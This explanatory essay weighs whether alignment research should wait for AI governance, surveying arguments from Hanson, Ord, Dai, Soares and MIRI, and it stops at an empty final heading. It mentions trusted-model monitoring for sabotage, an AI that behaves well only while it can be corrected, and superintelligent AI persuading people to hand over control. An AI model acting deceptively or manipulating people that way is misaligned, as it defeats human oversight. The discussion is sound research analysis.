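# Should Alignment Research Wait for Governance When AGI Seems Less Urgent?

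## What is being decided, and three meanings of urgency

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders have warned that humans could lose control of it. Alignment research responds to that danger with technical work to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Governance work seeks laws and treaties, and above all a governance regime. Here, a governance regime means binding, enforced rules, national or international, that can delay or stop the building of AGI, which excludes voluntary pledges.

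While AGI seems close, most people who worry about it want more alignment research and more governance. The choice gets harder if AGI is further off than they feared, or if its benefits can wait. Should people then do less alignment research until a regime exists that can hold AGI back, or should they do as much as ever?

### The two kinds of work

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine cheap machines that could do almost all human work, including scientific research. Because these machines could also do AI research, early versions might quickly build better ones and reach superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. The border between AGI and superintelligence matters little for questions of timing, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately leaves both terms loose. US federal documents use "super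 intelligence" much more broadly. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term means exactly what the old one did, so a federal notice about "super intelligence" may concern an ordinary chatbot.

Suppose a company wants to use a powerful model that it does not fully trust. Alignment researchers can use a weaker, trusted model to monitor what the stronger one does and pass anything suspicious to a person. They can then plant sabotage and measure how much gets through. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, counts such methods among the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover. Other alignment researchers work on interpretability (finding out what happens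 inside a model) or on tests of how models behave.

Governance work includes drafting a law, winning votes for it and working out how an inspector would detect a breach. One example is the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that three members of the US Congress put forward in late 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and a federal testing body could limit how fast a company's models grow in capability. Other proposals are international. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a plan under which states might halt development for decades.

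### Three dates

Much of the disagreement is about the order of three dates. The *buildable date* is when some developer could build AGI, safe or not. The *alignment date* is when developers could build aligned AGI, meaning AGI that people can rely on not to act against human interests. The *regime date* is when a governance regime could hold AGI back.

The alignment date depends on how much risk one will accept, because Bostrom models the chance of catastrophe as declining gradually while safety work goes on. Two people who agree on every technical fact could therefore put the date many years apart. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. Someone willing to accept a one-in-ten chance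 of disaster would lift the ban much sooner.

Alignment research brings the alignment date forward. It may also bring the buildable date forward if part of it makes AI more powerful or easier to sell, which is called capability spillover. Governance affects when developers actually build AGI. Under an effective regime, a company that could build AGI in 2040 would do so later, or never. The stricter proposals would also push back the buildable date, because they restrict research into better AI methods as well as the training of large models.

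Suppose, for illustration, that the buildable date is 2040 and the alignment date is 2050. A regime would have to be in force by 2040 and hold for ten years. If extra research moved the alignment date to 2045, the halt would need to last only five years and would have fewer chances to break down. Without a regime, somebody would build AGI in 2040, and the only technical protection would be what researchers had worked out by then.

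A halt reduces the risk of the eventual step to AGI only if somebody uses the extra time to learn how to take it more safely. State risk builds up for every year spent in a given condition, whereas people incur step risk once, by making a transition, however long they wait first. The years before AGI carry state risk, for instance from engineered pandemics or war between great powers, and building the first AGI carries step risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's working paper on slowing AI down, Gan (2026) points out that spreading the same advances over more months adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

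### How alignment research pays

If no regime holds, alignment research can still raise the chance that people survive the first AGI. That depends on developers using its findings, and Bostrom and his co-authors warned in 2020 that a race could make developers less willing to accept delays for installing and testing safeguards. But without a regime, there is little else to rely on.

If a regime does hold, AGI stays unbuilt until people judge it safe. Research is then valuable because it brings that day, and the benefits of AGI, forward. In Gan's scenario, a regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe, and without new safety knowledge the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap. Safety research must therefore halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to the task, so the company needs at least 17 months or so.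 If the research were half as productive, it would need about 34 months. Gan allows only 30 months for all of development, because he assumes a rival would catch up if it took longer. These figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Whatever the true numbers are, better research shortens the wait under the same rule.

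A line of rough algebra puts the two payoffs side by side. Let *q* be the chance that a regime holds AGI back until the alignment date. Then the value of a given piece of alignment research is about

(1 − *q*) × Δ*p* × *V* + *q* × Δ*t* × *B*

where Δ*p* is how much the research raises the chance that the first AGI goes well, *V* is what people lose if it goes badly, Δ*t* is how many years sooner aligned AGI arrives because of the research, and *B* is what each of those years is worth. Reality will be messier. A regime might hold for six years and then collapse, in which case research done during those six years pays off in the first term after all. Research results might also change *q* itself, by persuading governments that the problem is hard, or that it isn't. Still, the formula is good enough to show that "less urgent" can mean very different things.

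### Three ways urgency can fall

*AGI is further off.* A forecaster who expected AI to do all AI research by the end of 2027 now expects this around 2045, because progress has stalled. Forethought uses both years as scenarios, and published forecasts differ by at least as much. The danger is less urgent in the sense that it will take longer before somebody could build unaligned AGI. The formula has no separate term for this delay, but the delay affects Δ*p*, since research done today may matter either more or less after twenty years, and *q*, since governments have longer to set up a regime. Neither effect alone determines whether people should do less research now.

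*The benefits can wait.* Someone who cares about humanity over many centuries thinks a cure for ageing in 2080 is nearly as good as one in 2050. For this person, little is lost with each year that aligned AGI is delayed, and *B* is small. The size of *B* depends partly on values. Bostrom and colleagues want progress to come "soon enough" for people now alive to enjoy some of it, and they grant that people will weigh that aim differently. It also depends on facts, because *B* includes the state risk of the years spent waiting. If aligned AGI would help to prevent pandemics and wars, even a very patient person has some reason to hurry. A small *B* does not change the first term, so a person in no hurry for the benefits has as much reason as anyone to want the first AGI to go well.

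*A regime is on its way.* An official expects that, before any company can build AGI, the great powers will sign and enforce a treaty against building it. That expectation raises *q*, which shifts the value of alignment research from survival towards earlier benefits. If *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the weight on survival falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and the weight on earlier benefits rises from 0.2 to 0.9. So confidence in a regime makes the speed of research matter more to anyone who wants the benefits soon.

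These changes can happen separately. A slump in AI progress makes the danger less urgent, but a patient with a fatal illness still can't wait any longer for the benefits. A breakthrough could make the danger imminent while someone with a long view still sees no rush for the benefits, and that person has especially good reason to want a regime. Both terms of the formula shrink only for someone who believes both that a regime will hold and that the benefits can wait. Much of the appeal of postponing alignment research comes from confusing those two beliefs with the separate belief that AGI is far away.

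Belief in a coming regime also differs from the other two in what supports it. A long timeline is a forecast about technology, and patience about the benefits is largely a value judgement, but a regime exists only if people create it. So far they have not. The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and Congress has no clear consensus on a law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, Hashim and colleagues note, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Each country may also gain by defecting from a halt that would leave all of them better off. Until a regime is in force, *q* is a guess. If people give up alignment research because of that guess and it is wrong, they will face the first AGI with less protection than they could have had.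 Expecting a treaty can also make one less likely, if the people who expect it stop working for it.

### Strict and marginal priority

"Governance before alignment" can be a strict ordering or a marginal one. Under the strict ordering, nobody does any alignment work until a governance regime exists. The marginal ordering concerns only where the next researcher or dollar should go, given what others are already doing. If a funder already pays for a hundred alignment researchers and two people who draft treaties, a third drafter may well do more good than a hundred-and-first researcher, even if alignment research is more valuable overall.

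Hardly anyone defends the strict version. In *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, the forum writer sammyboiz (2024) complains that effective altruists (people who try to put money and work where they do the most good) give alignment too much weight compared with campaigning for regulation. This sounds close to the strict version, but it is a claim about where additional effort should go. One commenter, who thinks alignment is easier than people once expected, still wants the field to get funding. According to *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's public campaigning, the right order depends on how hard alignment is. Experts disagree about that, with great confidence on both sides, and the essay proposes working hard on alignment and slowing AI down at the same time.

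The opposite view is that alignment should come first and everything else should wait, because once people have aligned superintelligence, they can ask it to solve their remaining problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts this argument for many projects but argues that in many other cases preparation has to begin now. Strict orderings in either direction are easy to attack, since a single task that cannot wait is a counterexample. The marginal claims are harder to dismiss, and most of the real disagreement is about them.

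People in the field hold four positions. The *wait* group wants to put off most alignment research until AGI is closer, when researchers will have more money, better understanding and more advanced systems to study. The *start now* group answers that delaying some of the work would do harm, however distant AGI is. The *governance first* group would put the next money and people into building a governance regime, because without one developers may build AGI before the research is ready, or ignore its findings. The last group wants *aligned AGI soon*, because people keep dying of things it might cure. For many settings of his model, Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The positions can overlap, since a person may want alignment research to start at once and also think that the next dollar should go to governance.

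## The case for waiting until AGI is closer

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 2000s that most work on AI risk comes too early. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he expected AI to be a big part of the world once it arrived and thought it would then deserve a fair amount of effort. But he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several, and saw little that people could usefully do about it in the meantime.

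### Why Hanson would wait

People will know more about AGI later. Anyone who designs safeguards for it today has to guess how it will work, how it will fit into the economy and on what terms companies will sell it. Hanson accepts that engineers often study failures that never happen, but they do so with a particular design. For a nuclear plant, they can work out what would follow if a pipe burst, a strut broke, or both. He thinks people almost never manage this with only a sketchy description of a system that nobody has built.

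Hanson (2022) points out in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that money invested now rather than spent will pay for far more analysis later.

Hanson also expects people to notice problems in time. He thinks most AI failures will be like car crashes, which are small, local and frequent enough for engineers to learn from. If an AI that scheduled a firm's taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do substantial damage before its owners or government cut off its supplies. Hanson compares this to a coup by human managers or generals, which existing safeguards usually prevent. He would rely on liability insurance to compensate bystanders harmed by cars, planes and the like. However, insurance would not help after a disaster that left no one alive to pay or receive compensation.

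Hanson told AI Impacts that it makes sense to build a field shortly before anyone needs it, but that starting ten times too early is "crazy". Many people who think AGI is distant still want to train researchers and establish alignment as a field, and he asks them to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. This comparison depends heavily on his forecast. For someone who expects AGI in thirty years, a closer comparison is thinking about atomic bombs in 1915, which would have been difficult but not absurd.

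### The exception for a sudden jump

Hanson agrees that one scenario would justify large early efforts if it were right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned that a single AI might improve so quickly that it overpowered everyone else before they could respond, a scenario known as "foom". Nobody could predict when such a system would take off or influence it afterward, so people would have to prepare at once. Hanson gives this scenario some chance, but a much smaller one than Yudkowsky does.

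Hanson calls the underlying issue lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few big steps rather than many small ones. Suppose that, on average, people expect AGI in 200 years. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 1 in 200, and he agrees this would be high enough to act on. If it depends on thousands of small advances, the delays and lucky breaks will roughly cancel out. AGI might then take 180 or 220 years, but it almost certainly won't arrive next year.

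Hanson thinks AI will probably progress through small advances because most innovation has worked that way. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the most-cited papers in any academic field account for only a modest share of all citations. Hanson also recalls an analysis of AlphaGo, the program that beat champion players of the board game Go. It found that the program's apparent leap in performance was on trend, given how much computing power its developers had used.

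But smooth progress would not guarantee a warning. People can learn about large failures from small ones only if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. An AI that behaved well while people could correct it, and badly once they couldn't, would give little warning even if its abilities grew gradually. So early work could be justified even without a sudden jump, and Wei Dai, another long-standing writer on AI risk, has replied to Hanson with further reasons to start.

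Even Hanson would not stop the work entirely. Somebody has to judge when to begin in earnest, and that requires knowing the subject well enough to be more or less working on it. He told AI Impacts that a hundred people thinking about future problems in the abstract would probably be enough, and that even ten might be. He would also consider a tracking system in which experts list the problems that AI cannot yet handle, so that people know when to begin.

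He worries more about the enthusiasts around those experts. For fifty years people have announced that space colonisation is about to start, and the public has learned to ignore them. If people hear for decades that AI is about to become dangerous, they may not listen when it does.

### Ord on when work is worth most

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, focuses more on when to do each kind of work than on whether to wait. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) covers every danger that could destroy humanity's future, with AI as a main example.

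Ord argues for delay because of what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing a distant problem clearly. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that another danger mattered more, or that she chose the wrong part of AI. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved her problem anyway, or regulation might have been the better thing to work on. She could have achieved more by starting later, with a clearer view and perhaps better tools. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to see the future, but he thinks she needlessly exposed herself to bad luck.

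Other kinds of work are more valuable early on. One is *course setting*, which means checking whether an effort is going in the wrong direction and correcting it. The sooner people do this, the less they waste. Another is *self-improvement*, by which Ord means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. Someone gets more use out of a degree earned at 22 than at 50, and an organisation benefits for longer if it gains political influence or reduces its risk of collapse early.

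*Growth* means using labour now to have more of it later. Ord estimates that money invested at a few per cent above inflation would buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment could do much better, because recruits bring in more recruits until a movement has reached most of the people it naturally appeals to. He thinks an hour of recruiting could very well produce a hundred hours of labour later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

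The last reason to start early is serial depth, the number of research stages that must follow one another. If solving alignment took five stages of four years each, it would take twenty years on any budget. Ord is least certain about this reason of all those on his list, because the business examples he knows of suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most. These examples may be a poor guide, since businesses seldom plan projects around ideas that nobody has had yet.

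Ord thinks it "quite plausible" that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He finds it just as plausible that early work on growth or direction produces ten times as much value. Suppose a funder in 2014 could pay for 100 researcher-years and expected AGI around 2040. Spending the money immediately on specific research would do as much good as fewer than 10 researcher-years shortly before AGI. Investing it would pay for about 200 researcher-years at that later point. Spending it on growth could do as much good as 1,000 of those later researcher-years, assuming Ord's "ten times" is also relative to later research.

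These are guesses, and Ord called for quantitative models, which other researchers have since built. But the gaps are wide enough that even large errors would not close them. Even if nearsightedness reduced the value of early research by only half, the funder would get the equivalent of 50 researcher-years by spending immediately and 200 by investing. The bigger danger is that AGI arrives before anyone has spent the savings.

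### Where the effort would go

In Ord's view, a longer timeline is a reason to shift effort from specific alignment research towards building skills, money, influence and people, because these stay useful whatever the final problem turns out to be. It is not a reason to do less about AI risk overall. Many of these resources also help with governance. An official who learns how AI works could later help write a treaty, or fund alignment research if that seems more urgent.

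But nearsightedness is also a problem for detailed governance work. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord noted that the leading AI companies, core technologies and geopolitical order might be different by 2035. A bill written around today's companies could become as outdated as an alignment technique designed for today's models. Nearsightedness is therefore a reason to favour general over specific preparation, but not automatically a reason to favour governance over alignment.

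Hanson is much less supportive of governance. He admits that a treaty against building a particular weapon can be worth having, but he doubts that people must coordinate on much in advance. In a 2026 post, *this time is always different*, he opposes a global pause on AI. He fears the powers a body would need to enforce one, and says that when authorities have blocked big changes, they have typically done so indefinitely. He also thinks people learn about AI mostly from experience with it, so they wouldn't learn much during a pause.

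If Hanson is right about how people learn, the stage at which a regime stops AI matters a great deal. Suppose a treaty had frozen AI in 2014. By 2040, researchers would have had 26 more years to think, but they would be able to foresee little more than in 2014. A halt just short of AGI would leave them with far better systems to study. Hanson probably overstates the point, because people can keep experimenting with existing models while nobody builds stronger ones.

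Both men tie the start of specific research to how close AGI is, not to whether a governance regime exists, so they would want it to begin as AGI approached even if governments had done nothing. Their case rests on AGI being a long way from buildable. Someone who is merely in no hurry for AGI's benefits can see the problem just as well, so nearsightedness gives them no reason to postpone research.

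### What happened after 2014

When Ord wrote his essay, the median expert in a recent survey of 174 expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The median among the leading researchers surveyed was 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. He recommended putting more emphasis on course setting, self-improvement and growth for a decade, then focusing more on specific research.

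Ord's median estimate is now 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. That is close to the old survey date, although the survey asked about a different milestone. But 2038 is only twelve years away, and Ord gives an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. The reasoning in his 2014 essay implies that the balance should already have shifted somewhat towards specific research. He still recommends some projects that take years to produce results, including new research fields.

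Hanson's plan to wait for a signal looks weaker in light of later forecasts. Ord reproduces a graph from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which shows the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus falling from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. If the forecast fell at a steady rate, somebody who planned to start work once AGI seemed 20 years off would have had less than two years before it seemed 5 years off, which is very little time to build a field. Forecasts may be wrong, and Hanson puts more trust in researchers' experience of slow progress than in their guesses about dates. But anyone who waits needs some way to tell when to start, and the Metaculus forecast changed abruptly, whether or not the technology did.

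An estimate of a century is also much harder to defend now than it was in 2019. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that current AI already counts as AGI. He sets the bar higher but calls the question debatable. Hanson's more general advice has held up better, because he always thought it reasonable to work on concrete problems in existing systems. Researchers who test monitoring methods on today's models are doing that, so his advice to wait no longer applies to them, even if AGI is still decades away.

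Ord's belief in growth has some support. About ten years ago Allan Dafoe told him about "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. This example shows that a small group could build a useful field within a decade, starting when most experts thought AGI was far away. But it is a single success, picked by someone who favours such projects, so it can't show that field-building usually produces a tenfold gain.

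Research is also hard to separate from growing the field. Ord acknowledged in 2014 that some early specialist research might be necessary to find out whether a risk was credible, to win academic respect and to keep a movement going. One reader replied that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while those who only talk about research attract people who do the same. An early alignment paper might therefore be worth writing because it persuades ten students to enter the field, even if it contributes little to the final solution.

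In January 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, reopened discussion of Ord's essay. Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the site to feature, asked whether the movement had divided its resources correctly over the decade and invited readers to vote on whether it should have invested more in community growth and less in research. A commenter called Mjreard thought the movement did not have enough talent and power for big problems, and that people had repeatedly taken resources from projects that were good at producing growth. Yet Mjreard also called the decade "a pretty marked success". Ulf Graf thought more growth might have been worthwhile and pointed to the School for Moral Ambition, which encouraged Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre said she based her answer largely on her view that people who expect AGI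 soon have too much influence on the discussion.

These are the opinions of three people who chose to comment, and they were discussing effective altruism as a whole, including its work on other causes. None of them compared the results of an extra year of research with those of an extra year of recruitment. That comparison would require knowing how much of the early alignment research is still useful.

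## The case for starting alignment research now, however distant AGI is

Hanson is willing to wait partly because he trusts society to control AI as it already controls other powerful things. Firms, cities and nations are stronger than any one person, and in his view smarter, yet people keep them largely in check. Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, credited this to law, competition, social norms and politics. A company that harms outsiders can expect lawsuits, lost customers and hostile governments, so its owners have good reason to manage it well. These pressures might fail in the sudden jump that Yudkowsky feared. Hanson still considered that scenario the main reason for society to worry about AI risk so early.

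Wei Dai disagreed in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he drafted that August and posted in 2019. He gives four reasons, which are "disjunctive" in that any one would be enough without the others. None of them depends on a sudden jump.

### Four dangers of a gradual transition

Hanson points out that older generations slowly lose control of the world to younger ones and still live comfortably on their savings. Dai doubts that AIs would treat humans the same way, because he thinks property rights will probably fail once AIs are far more capable than the human owners. The danger comes from the size of that gap, so it makes little difference whether one AI pulls ahead in a month or thousands do so over decades. A commenter on Hanson's post suggests that the AIs might keep the peace among themselves, and that people could then use the friendlier ones for protection. But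 this would require some of the AIs to be friendly, and alignment research is meant to make them so.

Dai also expects alignment to be expensive, because making an AI have the right values and keep them is an extra requirement that probably raises the cost of both designing and running the system. If the first human-level AIs on the market don't meet that requirement, anyone who later builds aligned ones will enter the market late with a more expensive product. Ordinary competition could then lead to a bad outcome over many years. One commenter objected that developers will work on control anyway, since nobody wants an AI they can't control, but granted that full alignment with human values is different and probably much harder.

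The next danger is that AIs gradually take over the economy. This could be slow by AI standards and still leave people too little time to work out how to give AIs good values. Dai fears that human values would shape only a very small share of the universe, even if every property right were respected. Hanson is less troubled. In his 2017 post he wrote that it seemed very hard, and not obviously worthwhile, for the present generation to control later ones, human or artificial. So they disagree about what would count as a loss as well as about what AI will do.

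Finally, Dai thinks superintelligence might follow soon after human-level AI makes the difficulty of alignment obvious. Superintelligent AIs could probably change what people believe and want, through propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments, and so could persuade even someone whose savings were secure to give them away. Dai says he doesn't know how he would secure his mind without an equally capable, aligned AI to protect him.

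The four reasons aren't independent, because they all assume that AIs become far more capable than people without sharing human values. If they were independent, and each had a one-in-five chance of being right, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one was right. The shared assumption makes that chance lower. The reasons also show only that a gradual transition could go badly. A gradual danger may give plenty of warning, and people could start work then.

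### The exchange with Hanson

Hanson made that reply in the comments on Dai's post, repeating that people would know more later and have more to spend. Other readers asked what sign people should wait for. One answer was that people in the AI industry would notice problems in time, as people in other industries do. Another commenter replied that some people at DeepMind and OpenAI had already noticed a problem and started working on it. This commenter added that even if AI took several years to push people aside, there might be too little time to solve alignment from scratch, and too much money in AI for anyone to stop.

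Hanson answered that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". He allowed that some problems take a certain amount of time regardless of resources, but said AI risk doesn't look like one of them. Most of the later argument was about this claim.

One commenter noted that a thousandfold increase in resources had not made various scientific fields advance a thousand times faster. Perhaps the easy discoveries had already been made, or only a few exceptional researchers mattered, or crowded fields made it hard for scientists to find each other's best work. Another thought alignment resembled inventing general relativity, where fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and even fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times sooner. A third guessed that a software project's output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm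 of the number of programmers, in which case going from 10 programmers to 1,000 would only triple the output.

Hanson also had some support. One commenter found it plausible that AI safety, like public-key encryption, needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make. Many teams could then try independently, each adding to the chance of success, so extra money would be very useful even if it came late.

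Dai himself argued that alignment already had enough funding but lacked talented people, and that talent could not be saved for later. In his view, a researcher who stays away from alignment this year does not cause an extra researcher to appear in twenty years. Money saved now would join a pool that is already large by then, and would be just as hard to turn into good researchers. Hanson replied that there was nothing to debate unless people could move something to a later time, whether they called it resources or talent. Dai's argument works well against saving money but less well against Ord's advice to recruit, because a researcher who spends the year teaching students may well produce more researchers later.

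Dai and Hanson also disagreed about how close AGI was. Dai cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did not think a sudden jump was very likely but still considered alignment research urgent. Christiano had given a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, and 35 per cent within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them, arguing that a century of steady automation suggested a much later date. He added that researchers in most fields ask for more money for their own field. Dai answered that Christiano could earn more elsewhere and was funding other people's alignment research himself. But when Hanson asked for a good argument that AGI was coming soon, Dai admitted that he didn't know of a really good one.

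Dai wrote that the safest approaches to alignment seem to require answers to several hard philosophical problems, which could take a century to solve even if people started at once. He called starting only after a clear ten-year warning "pretty hopeless". He thought the difficulty of these problems also justified looking for equally safe approaches that don't depend on solving them. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected useful work to begin once people could see real systems. Dai asked why people couldn't do both kinds of work.

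Christiano had come to favour a less ambitious goal than Dai's. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, a podcast episode by Wiblin and Harris (2019), he said he used to think an AI must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He now thought it might be enough for AI to respect short-term human preferences, so that people stayed informed and could correct its course later. On this view, people could leave the deepest philosophical problems until after AGI, and Dai's century would no longer be a deadline. However, people can correct an AI's course only while their judgement is still their own, so the plan depends on avoiding the persuasion that Dai fears.

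### Why more people may not help

Much of this argument depends on serial depth, which matters a great deal to Dai's side. Ord listed it among his reasons for starting early but was unsure how much it mattered.

Suppose a problem has five stages that must be done in order, and each takes three years no matter how many people work on it. A warning comes ten years before somebody can build AGI, and governments immediately hire every good researcher they can find. When the ten years are up, the researchers will have finished three stages and a third of the fourth. They will need another five years, however much money was saved for the emergency.

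This does not mean everybody must start today. Delaying the same fifteen-year project by ten years would make it miss the deadline only if AGI became buildable between fifteen and twenty-five years from now. If AGI came sooner, even an immediate start would be too late, and if it came later, the project would finish in time either way. Someone who is sure AGI is a century away can therefore wait, unless the project is as deep as Dai suspects.

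Waiting for better tools is a common reason for delay and may save a lot of money, but it does not bring the result forward as long as the early stages are on the right track. In the same example, suppose new tools arrive in ten years and cut each of the five stages from three years to one. People who wait for the tools will finish in year fifteen, exactly when they would have finished if they had started now and never used them. People who start now and switch to the tools when they arrive will finish before the end of year twelve.

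Economists have hardly measured how much of research has to be done in sequence. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell imagines a robot factory whose engineers want to speed up production. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. But Trammell also thinks that a lack of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. That history supports Hanson's side, so Dai's side has to explain why alignment would be unusually hard to divide.

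### Yudkowsky and Soares on serial time

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) used "Friendly AI" (FAI) for roughly what others now call aligned superintelligence. He expected its design to depend on mathematics and deep insights, whereas developers could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power. A richer world could pay for more of everything at once, which would help unfriendly AI more. He therefore thought slower economic growth would probably be good, and preferred a world that reached unfriendly AI in 2055 to one that reached it in 2035.

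*Economic growth and parallelization of work* makes the opposite argument. If growth saves researchers time on other tasks, each of them can do more thinking in one career before someone new has to learn the subject from the beginning. Growth would then help the very research that can't be divided among many people. Whether it does depends on what people gain from it. A driverless car may give a researcher an extra hour a day without necessarily helping them reach a difficult idea any sooner.

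Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) against researchers who excused their work's side effect of advancing AI capabilities on the grounds that it helped alignment more. His simplified model assumes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, for instance with 180 researchers working for five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each and can't be sped up by adding people. The four can run in parallel, so the whole project takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Research that makes AGI arrive two years sooner would then leave alignment unfinished when AGI arrives, even if that research completed all 900 person-years of divisible work.

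Soares thinks the most serial work is the kind that needs new concepts or a theory of minds. A field may have to train a generation of researchers in a half-right theory before some of them can see past it. Closely observing how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide among many people working at once. He stresses that reality is more complicated than his model, and he doesn't want everyone to switch to theory.

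Both the 25-year figure and the claim that alignment cannot succeed without the slow pieces are assumptions. One commenter argued that less rigorous methods might be good enough to align AI of roughly human ability. That AI could then help people align its successors, provided nobody built them too soon. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises the worry that automation across science might come too late, after people had lost much of the time they needed.

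### Nobody can list the stages in advance

The strongest objection to these arguments is that nobody knows what the stages are. A mathematician can say which parts of a finished proof depended on others, but alignment has no finished proof. One commenter on Soares pointed out that prioritising serial work assumes somebody can recognise it and assign the right people to it. Often that is possible only after seeing the results of parallel research. The commenter also noted that Soares took his examples from mathematics and theoretical work. Engineering is much easier to divide, as rapid technological progress during wars suggests.

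A commenter on Soares's side replied that the choice of examples was no accident. He or she argued that researchers did not know how to align an AGI even in principle, so they had no engineering problem to divide up. Once they had a framework, a huge number of engineers could probably work on it. Another commenter disagreed, saying that researchers already had some promising approaches and that theory was unlikely to achieve much beyond toy problems.

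The reply explains why alignment might begin with slow theoretical work, but not which theory to work on, so a researcher may work for ten years on the first stage of a project that leads nowhere. The possibility that some stages need AI systems that don't exist yet would help Hanson more than the objection itself does. If the second stage requires a model that nobody can build before 2040, researchers who finish the first stage in 2029 will wait at least eleven years to continue.

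Still, if we don't know what the stages are, we have little reason to be confident that there are only a few. Someone who waits for a ten-year warning is betting that the work will take ten years or less. Trying the first stage is one of the few ways to learn whether that is a good bet. Researchers might also find ways to shorten the chain, and *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work?* invites readers to suggest some.

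### Research as insurance

One reason to start alignment research early, however many stages there are, is that its results can be stored. Once someone has published a proof or a testing method, keeping it costs almost nothing. A governance regime, by contrast, protects people only as long as governments enforce it. A treaty needs inspectors and money every year, and a new government can abandon it.

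If AGI becomes buildable in 2046 and alignment takes the five three-year stages described above, researchers who start in 2026 would finish in 2041. Those who wait for a warning in 2036 would finish in 2051, so a regime would have to hold AGI back for five years. If governments have an even chance of setting one up by 2046, and it has a one-in-twenty chance of collapsing in each year after that, the chance that it is set up and lasts until the research is finished is only about 39 per cent. Starting in 2026 would avoid the need for this delay, provided developers use what the researchers have found.

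The numbers are invented, but the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If people do the research early and a governance regime holds, they may have wasted some money and some careers, whereas if they wait and no regime comes, they may face the first AGI without protection and have no second attempt.

Alignment research done early as insurance may not help when it is needed. Its results may not apply to the AGI that people eventually build. If all five stages are necessary, completing only four may achieve very little, although a good monitoring method would help on its own. If the field shuts down after publishing its results, it may also lose the people who understood them.

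Even as insurance, early research can cost too much. The need for serial work is a reason to start early but not to spend heavily at first, because extra people don't speed up work that has to be done in sequence. In Soares's model, four researchers could do all of the serial work over 25 years, and the other 180 could join for the last five. If only one in ten of the early researchers did useful work, the field would need about forty of them at the start. That is fewer than the hundred people Hanson was willing to have thinking about future problems, although he wanted them mainly to keep watch.

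## The case for putting governance first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, no longer expects that work to succeed in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. He saw a little more hope in politics, because policymakers had begun to discuss the danger seriously after the release of ChatGPT.

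MIRI made an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI its main aim, and campaigns publicly for it. It still does some alignment research, but much less than before, and doubts that this research will succeed unless governments give researchers more time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* expresses hope for a halt "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward".

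### Why time comes first

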